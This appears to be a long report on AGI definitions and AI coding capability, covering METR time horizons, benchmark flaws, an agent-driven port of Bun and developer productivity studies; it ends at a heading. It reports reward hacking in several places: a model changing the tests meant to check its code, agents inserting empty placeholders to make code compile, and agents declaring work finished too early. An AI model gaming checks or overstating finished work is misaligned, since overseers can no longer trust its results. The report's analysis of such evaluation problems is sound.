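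Another reply to Chollet's objection is that a company may not care how slowly a model learned, because it can train the model once, at great expense, and then run thousands of copies. This works for skills that the company can foresee and has data for, but much less well for original research, where there may be no earlier examples to train on. Chollet's objection therefore counts heavily against treating coding scores as evidence of general intelligence, and less heavily against using a record of real discoveries in unfamiliar fields. His own approach has not produced a decisive test either. Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the standard setup, according to the AGI Society, but the test's organisers say that even mastering the puzzles would not prove AGI.

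### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

A system might become very good at tasks a computer can check, such as coding and formal proofs, while learning little that helps with other work.

Fletcher and Khan distinguish between closed and open worlds. In a closed world, somebody has specified the task and knows what a good answer looks like. In an open one, goals conflict, information is missing and the rules may change without warning. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some models may already have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Anthropic's Claude model codes about as well as the company's top engineers. Fletcher and Khan reply that matching people at coding is evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions. They add that search engines and spreadsheets have long outperformed people at single tasks without anyone calling them AGI.

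The comparison with spreadsheets is not quite fair, and Fletcher and Khan partly concede this. A spreadsheet cannot draft a contract, whereas one language model can perform plausibly in many settings. Research also calls for habits that should be useful elsewhere, such as noticing that an assumption was wrong. Some transfer is therefore likely, but Sequoia's recruiting story and Fletcher and Khan's argument are weak evidence of how much, because neither includes an experiment. A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model further on code and proofs alone, then compare the two on work such as advising a client or settling a dispute between colleagues.

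Even science as a whole lacks some of the difficulties of other work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that the physical world is not strategically trying to deceive the scientist who experiments on it. Negotiators and detectives may face people who are trying to deceive them. The same paper lists areas where human scientists remain superior to machines, including social intelligence, moral responsibility, physical grounding and the unwritten practical feel for experiments. It also lists the ability to recognise questions that are important "rather than merely tractable", which machines need for research itself.

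The narrow researcher is therefore not AGI under a definition that requires breadth, unless tests show that its abilities carry over. It also falls short of an economic standard that Fletcher and Khan describe, proposed by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. In Mann's test, employers hire for a job without knowing that the candidate is an AI. He would call AI "transformative", a term he prefers to AGI, once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. The narrow researcher would pass for only a few very well-paid jobs.

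### Does an AGI have to be able to do research?

The answer depends mainly on whether the comparison is with one person or with humanity. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes the broad view that a general system must be able to solve the full range of problems that humans can. It quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1958 prediction that machines would handle the same range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied". That range includes physics and software, so a machine that could do neither would not meet this standard.

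Hendrycks and colleagues compare the machine with a single well-educated adult and explicitly reject a standard that combines everyone's expertise. If adults who have never written a program or published a discovery count as generally intelligent, it is hard to see why a machine with the same abilities should not count too.

This objection does not apply to a weaker requirement, that an AGI be able to learn to do research even if it isn't yet good at it. Many adults who cannot program could learn to, given time and a decent teacher. A machine that could never learn to program or run a simple experiment, however much instruction it received, would lack something that general intelligence normally includes.

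General intelligence may not be enough for good research either. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) argues that intelligence, as developers currently build it, is not enough to automate progress. The artificial scientist it describes must come up with new ideas, investigate them without help and explain the results to people. If that is right, the first AGI might do office work competently but never discover anything.

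The narrow researcher has met one demanding requirement for AGI if research ability is necessary, but it still has to meet the others. If research ability isn't necessary, another system could reach AGI first without having done any research.

### Could it build the missing abilities?

The narrow researcher might still matter more than that office worker, because it could work on its own weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of system *Recursive AI* and define it separately from AGI, as AI that can independently carry out all of AI research and development and produce markedly more advanced AI. They say that some strategically important types of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it. By their definitions, then, a machine could transform AI research and still fail their test for AGI.

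Whether the narrow researcher would go on to pass depends partly on what work remains. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that most of it is "business-as-usual research and engineering". Khoja, who helped write the ten-ability definition, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later said that newer models had made him more confident. His forecast does not depend on AI doing the research. But if they are right about the remaining work, it is the kind that the narrow researcher does best. Such a system could add vision using methods that engineers already know, try hundreds of designs for long-term memory, and test each one by checking what the model remembers the next day.

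Other abilities are harder to check. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A system that improves models by running experiments and checking scores has little to guide it when no good score exists. It could write new tests, but somebody would have to judge whether a high score for, say, social understanding meant that the model understood people or had merely learned the test. The narrow researcher has never worked with people, so it is badly placed to judge this alone.

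If a machine that is good only at research and programming can build successors that are good at work nobody has learned to score, it is the direct forerunner of AGI, and whether it counts as AGI itself hardly matters. If it can't, its successors may see, hear and remember well but still be poor at that work. People would then have to supply the missing tests and much of the judgement, and AGI would arrive only as fast as they could do so.

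## How long a programming task can AI finish on its own?

GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week, and the length of task AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. METR released its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

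The week is the time a human would spend working on the task. An agent might finish the same task in an afternoon, or fail at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that people have often misread METR's chart because the measure behind it is complicated.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

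Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used length as a measure of difficulty because, according to METR's blog post of the same title (2025), agents often know how to do each step but struggle to string many together.

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The first suite combined RE-Bench, a larger set of software tasks called HCAST, and 66 new tasks that were much shorter.
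2. People with the relevant skills do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has succeeded at a task, METR estimates the time.
3. Each AI model attempts the tasks as an agent, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to the results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of the human time on the other.
5. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's two time horizons.

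The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is exactly one half. Because of the logarithms, the formula treats every doubling of length as an equal step up in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

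For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. (AXRP's podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds the longer figure to 4 hours 50.) Putting *p* = 0.8 into the formula gives

*b* × log₂(289 / 27) = ln 4,

with both horizons in minutes. The logarithm on the left is about 3.42 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so *b* is about 0.4.

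With that value, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 91% chance of completing a five-minute task, 71% for a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 22% for a forty-hour one. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the model fails at many tasks shorter than 4 hours 49 minutes and completes some much longer ones.

The formula also implies that Opus 4.5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That is hard to believe, because METR had already found that earlier models almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes. The fitted curve is reasonably accurate near the middle but poor at the ends, and an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares most about the high-reliability end.

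How much a new model improves on an earlier one can also depend on whether the horizon is measured at a 50% or an 80% success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, lists METR's first values for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5, released three months later, had a 50% horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so it was not much more reliable on short tasks.

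### From four minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. Most of the values come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by Lee (2026). The figure of about five hours for Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

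| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours (2 h 17 min on the first suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours or more |
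| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on the newest suite |

The series has gaps because METR does not have the staff to test every model, according to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has also changed the tasks twice, so a model's horizon can change even when the model stays the same, as happened with GPT-5.

The values from Opus 4.6 onwards are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the newest reported rate. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" on Twitter.

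To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Its suite had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

A model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. Suppose *b* in the formula is 0.4 and a model completes half of the 16-hour tasks it tries, so its horizon is 16 hours. If it had completed 60% of them, its horizon would be about 32 hours. With only 19 long tasks, that difference of ten percentage points is about two tasks.

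METR has responded by adding longer tasks. Most tasks in the first suite took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report of February 2026. The second suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), came out in January 2026 with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In its announcement of TH1.1 (2026), METR reported that the upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon had fallen from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was nearly beyond the new suite's range too, and METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

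The November update (TH2) therefore adds tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the tasks that needed judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The new figure for Astra roughly fits the old series. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February, and horizons double every 3.6 months, a leading model released seven months later should reach about 46 hours. This is a weak check, because the same calculation gives 20 hours from the low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval and 250 from the high end, and Faisal gives no interval for Astra.

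### How long would people really take?

A time horizon measured in human hours can only be as accurate as METR's figures for how long people take, and for the longest tasks most of those figures are estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), written by a LessWrong user in November 2026, reworked the analysis to include the uncertainty in these times, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A more serious possibility is that the human times are all wrong in the same direction, for example because METR happened to hire unusually fast people. If that error were as large as the typical difference between one person and another,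 every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon might then be 5 hours or 28 hours.

METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. If three people finish in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the task is clearly harder than that for a typical person. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%, so not all of METR's simplifications overstate what AI can do.

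The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This is because if every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error in METR's task times that grows with the length of the task, which would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the times for the one-minute tasks are right, but the 16-hour tasks would take a typical programmer 32 hours. Going from one minute to 16 hours takes about ten doublings, and going to 32 hours takes about eleven, so AI would have been improving about 10% faster than METR's figures suggest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

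Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is much harsher, arguing that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that the sample is a real problem for any single horizon estimate. A biased sample distorts the estimated growth rate much less, provided that the bias was about the same for short and long tasks.

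The length of a task also depends on whose time is measured. METR's figures are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). A task that takes METR's contractor 40 hours might therefore take the engineer who maintains that code four hours. This matters for the automated coder milestone because an AI company deciding whether it could do without its engineers would compare the AI with people who know its code very well.

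### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR has published several doubling times, for different periods and task suites. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| TH1.1, with older values for the earliest models | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
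| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 suite | Recent models, as reported | 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR's original chart showed the length of tasks AI can finish doubling every seven months. Some press accounts give the chart's figure as four months, but that describes the faster growth that came later.

The change from 89 days to about 110 in the last two rows may not be a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks in between. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. The evidence is good enough to say that horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than they did before, but not whether growth has sped up or slowed down within 2026.

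Each doubling of the horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can say AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale that has equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability provides one.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to correct. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

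GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was about 40, so the leading models passed through most of this easy range in 2023 and 2024. Some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve than it looked. All the growth since o1 has been above 30 minutes, where Fithian found no such effect, so the effect does not explain why recent growth has been fast.

This fast progress might still be specific to programming and similar work. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on both fields, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

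### What happens when a model cheats?

Another problem is that a model can sometimes pass an automatically scored task without doing it, for example by changing the test that is supposed to check its code. Somebody then has to decide how to count the attempt.

METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It got three different time horizons depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and did not consider the results robust.

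How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If *b* is 0.4 and these attempts are the only data, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 26 and 70 hours.

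Counting cheats as failures matches how an employer would judge a doctored test delivered in place of working code. But it could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding the attempts may be less neutral than it looks, because a model may be more likely to cheat on the tasks it finds hardest, and the evaluator would then be removing mostly failures. Counting cheats as successes is the hardest option to defend as a measure of programming, although finding a hole in a scoring system does take some skill.

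Evaluators count cheating as success when they don't notice it, and they are more likely to miss it in a week's worth of code than in a ten-line function. For a model that cheats often, it seems best to publish the range of estimates instead of choosing one number.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

Programmers rarely get jobs as tidy as METR's. Witkin's strongest evidence on this point comes from METR, which has listed several ways in which its original tasks differ from real work:

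- A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended goals and value judgements.
- The AI does not have to work with, or compete against, anyone else.
- Few tasks require it to make good use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish it heavily for a single mistake.

Lee adds that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

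In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues responded to this objection by rating many of the tasks for features that make real work difficult, then comparing the messier tasks with the tidier ones. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both. This is reasonable evidence that progress has not been confined to the tidiest tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because even the messier tasks in the suite had answers that a computer could score.

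The more open-ended tasks in the November update are a better answer, though METR has only a few that depend heavily on judgement. Faisal quotes Matt Putz of METR telling MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". It will therefore take longer to establish a trend for them.

How clearly a task is specified may matter as much as its length. When Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra pointed out that agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but Cotra thought their horizon on extremely well-specified projects like these was already more than 100 hours. An engineer writing a C compiler can look up what the language requires and test the result on existing programs, while few people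 starting a new product have anything so precise to work from.

AI does much worse on workplace tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That would be surprisingly low if a week-long horizon applied to every kind of technical work. "About a week" is best understood as a result for tasks like METR's, and another set of equally long tasks could give a very different number.

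### Are very long tasks just many short ones?

Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon still makes sense once tasks take several weeks. Five people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though its parts still affect one another. In a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the stock list. Projects that would take one person years nearly always consist of smaller pieces.

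On this view, hardly any year-long programming project is a single task in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Cotra compares such projects to a school arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which amounts to a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one hard conjecture may be an exception.

If this is right, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would divide up the work, other agents would do the pieces, and all of them would keep detailed records. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and documentation than any human team would tolerate.

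Cotra does not expect this to work completely. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole, which they never fully write down. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that sense might itself take two months.

Reliability is another obstacle. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each part of a ten-part project has about a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right the first time. At 80% per part, the chance is still only about 11%. An agent would therefore need a 50% horizon much longer than 80 hours to complete 80-hour tasks "consistently". Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, and Mythos Preview's was at least four times as long, based on the 80% figure of 4 hours in Naam's version of METR's chart. At those ratios, an agent that completed 80-hour tasks 80% of the time would have a 50% horizon of between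 320 and 880 hours.

Agents are much more likely to finish a long project if they can tell when a part has gone wrong. With a reliable test for each part, an agent with a 50% chance of success needs two attempts per part on average, so ten parts take about twenty attempts, which might be practical. Without such tests, a mistake in the second part can spoil the eight that follow before anyone notices. The divisibility argument is therefore strongest for projects like the C compiler, where good tests exist for the pieces as well as the whole.

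One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team, rather than one person. A project that would take one programmer two years but a team only a month would count as a month-long task. The two measures are similar for most of METR's earlier tasks, because a team can't fix a small bug much faster than one person can. They could differ greatly for very long projects.

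If AI improved at a steady exponential rate in team time, the growth rate of its horizon in one person's time would rise as it reached tasks that teams can divide. The curve on METR's chart would then bend upwards without any acceleration in the AI's underlying ability. It could also bend upwards because AI really was improving faster, and the chart alone would not show which was happening.

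## What do coding tests and real software projects show?

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Until 2026, the coding scores that AI companies quoted most often measured the share of real bugs an agent could fix, which is a simpler measure. These scores rose from about 30% to about 80% in under two years, but many of the test problems turned out to be faulty. Large software projects and the records of companies whose engineers use AI provide a different kind of evidence.

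### How a repository benchmark works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source *repositories*, each holding the code and history of a software project written in Python. Each problem comes from a bug that somebody reported and a programmer fixed with a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the software.

The agent gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and changes the code without seeing the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and are run again to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

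The programmer who fixed the bug usually wrote the tests, so the tests may reject other correct fixes. Software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure of whether AI could solve real software problems.

### What faulty tests and leaked answers do to a score

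*Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved 31.8% of SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, but it had risen only six percentage points in the previous six months.

To find out whether the models or the test had caused scores to stop improving, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. In another case, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmer fixed at once, but the agent gets a description of only one.

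Faults like these affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If the other problems are sound, an agent that fixed every bug correctly but could not guess the unstated requirements would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

By contrast, exposure to the tasks during training raises scores. The bugs and their fixes are public, so a model may have already read them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) to see what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini produced the correct change for one problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

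A model that remembers the original fix can also supply a detail that a faulty test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the bug report did not, and that had been introduced in a later version of the software. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Memory may not have caused that gain, but a difference of a few points no longer showed which model was the better programmer.

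OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

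The best model failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of its failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks that the agents identified, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified. It may have passed them by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering the answers or submitting incomplete work that a lax test accepted. Its score of 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low.

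The improvement is still real. Even if all 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken had changed from a failure to a pass during the eight months, they would explain only 34 of the 57 points gained. At least 23 points therefore came from tasks in which nobody had found a fault. OpenAI checks its rivals' favourite tests as well as its own and has a commercial interest in which ones people trust, but both audits also cast doubt on scores it had published itself.

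Good scores on these benchmarks are evidence that an agent can fix a bug once somebody has found, described and isolated it. That would save an engineer a lot of work. But the scores are weak evidence that a company could do without the engineer, who also has to decide which bugs matter and deal with any problems each fix causes.

### Maintaining software over many changes

The EvoClaw benchmark comes closer to testing that, because agents develop a program through a long series of changes and their earlier mistakes stay in the code. Cao reports that scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in this setting, across 12 leading models in four harnesses. Cao, who works at an investment firm, argues that agents will transform software, so this result counts against his case. His June 2026 paper does not cover models released since.

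Compounding errors can produce a fall of this size even if the agent programs equally well throughout the project. If an agent gets each change right 80% of the time, but a change works only when all the earlier ones do, its average success rate over nine changes is about 38%. In practice, the agent could repair an earlier mistake if it noticed it.

EvoClaw is therefore better evidence than SWE-bench of whether agents can replace engineers, because companies keep their software for years. An agent that fixes four bugs in five may be a very good assistant to an engineer who catches the fifth but still be a poor replacement for that engineer.

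### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. It was originally written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and small memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

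*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a detailed account of a rewrite that used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success. However, anyone can download the new version and test it.

The work went through several stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out when the program could safely free each piece of memory.
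2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
3. The new code did not run at first. Agents divided up about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had found, and fixed them.
4. Agents ran Bun's tests and repaired the failures until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

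Up to 64 agents worked at once. The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. The project would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner made the large decisions. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the old structure so that his team would still recognise the code. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions rather than correcting the code himself. Early on, agents working in the same files undid one another's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification,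 and the problem stopped within a few hours. He also read much of the new code, checked that the tests were really running, and decided when to accept the result.

The existing tests provided the only reliable way to tell when the agents had finished. On one type of computer alone, Bun had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. Bun's team had written them in TypeScript to check Bun's behavior, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. The programmer Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because it let software automate much of the work. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

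Even so, the tests missed at least 19 new bugs. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary action inside a check. Rust removes checks of that type from the finished product, so the action disappeared too, although the version developers use for testing still worked. Sumner says all 19 bugs are now fixed, and that the new version also corrects 128 bugs in the old one.

Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. If that is roughly right, the agents did far more work than a coding assistant normally saves. But the new program was meant to do what the old one did, so nobody had to work out what users wanted or design a new feature. Sumner also says that his team would never have spent a year on the translation, so the agents did not take over work that engineers would otherwise have done.

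### Large projects without ready-made tests

Few projects start with a finished program to copy and a million checks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gave agents large projects for which they had to build much of the testing themselves. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that an agent writes a set of tests, then uses them to keep improving the program. Bad decisions rarely ruin the project, because a test fails and the agent tries again.

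Two of the projects would each have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low. Redwood has not named the projects, so nobody else can check these judgements.

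As of March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tests. On a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks, the estimated horizon is only a third to a half as long as METR's, so the two kinds of task differ by a factor of 40 to 60. These are one organisation's rough estimates, but even if the gap is much smaller, AI's most spectacular projects are a poor guide to its effect on ordinary engineering.

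The agents did much worse when Redwood asked them to improve a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to just over a week. They had few good ideas, chose badly among the ideas they had, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. On Redwood's own research projects, the main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They sometimes thought a result was good when it was not.

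Agents showed poor judgement on the big software projects too. They set the wrong priorities, declared themselves finished too early and failed to tidy their code. Redwood says a person who knew little about the project could often spot these mistakes, and expects that 15 minutes of advice a day would help considerably.

Redwood also distinguishes between an agent checking its own work and a developer checking it during training. A developer may be able to score a task using an answer the agent never sees, which helps with training, but the agent still can't tell when it has gone wrong. Redwood thinks the drop in performance from tasks the agent can check to tasks only the developer can check is larger than the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

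On a project with good tests, agents might replace most of the hours that engineers would have worked, but not the person who sets the goals and notices when the work is going wrong. That would be consistent with the automated coder milestone, which lets researchers direct the AI, but it falls well short of replacing the researchers.

### Do programmers get more done?

In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to Dubach's blog, the developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. The tools in that trial are now far out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to treat engineers' own estimates of time saved, including Sumner's, with caution.

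*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead used company records to track 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, covering 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for AI to be used to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools.

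The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since the whole company was under pressure to produce more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If one developer's output rose by 50% while those coworkers' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36.

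The main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers produced about 12% more as soon as they started using it, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive may have used it most. The estimated average gain is 14% and 18% under two other methods, which compare developers who have started only with those who have not yet started. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they regard their own estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since few companies are so favourable to AI.

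The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain may have been due to chance. He and colleagues suggest this difference helps reconcile their findings with the slowdown METR found, which occurred on mature projects and over a shorter time.

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had removed all the human work from nine out of ten changes, each developer would have had time for about ten times as many. Output only doubled, so developers must still have spent a lot of time on the changes that AI wrote, or on other work. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how many engineers it could replace. The engineers were still there and producing more, which is evidence that AI helped them a lot.

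### Why code grows faster than finished software

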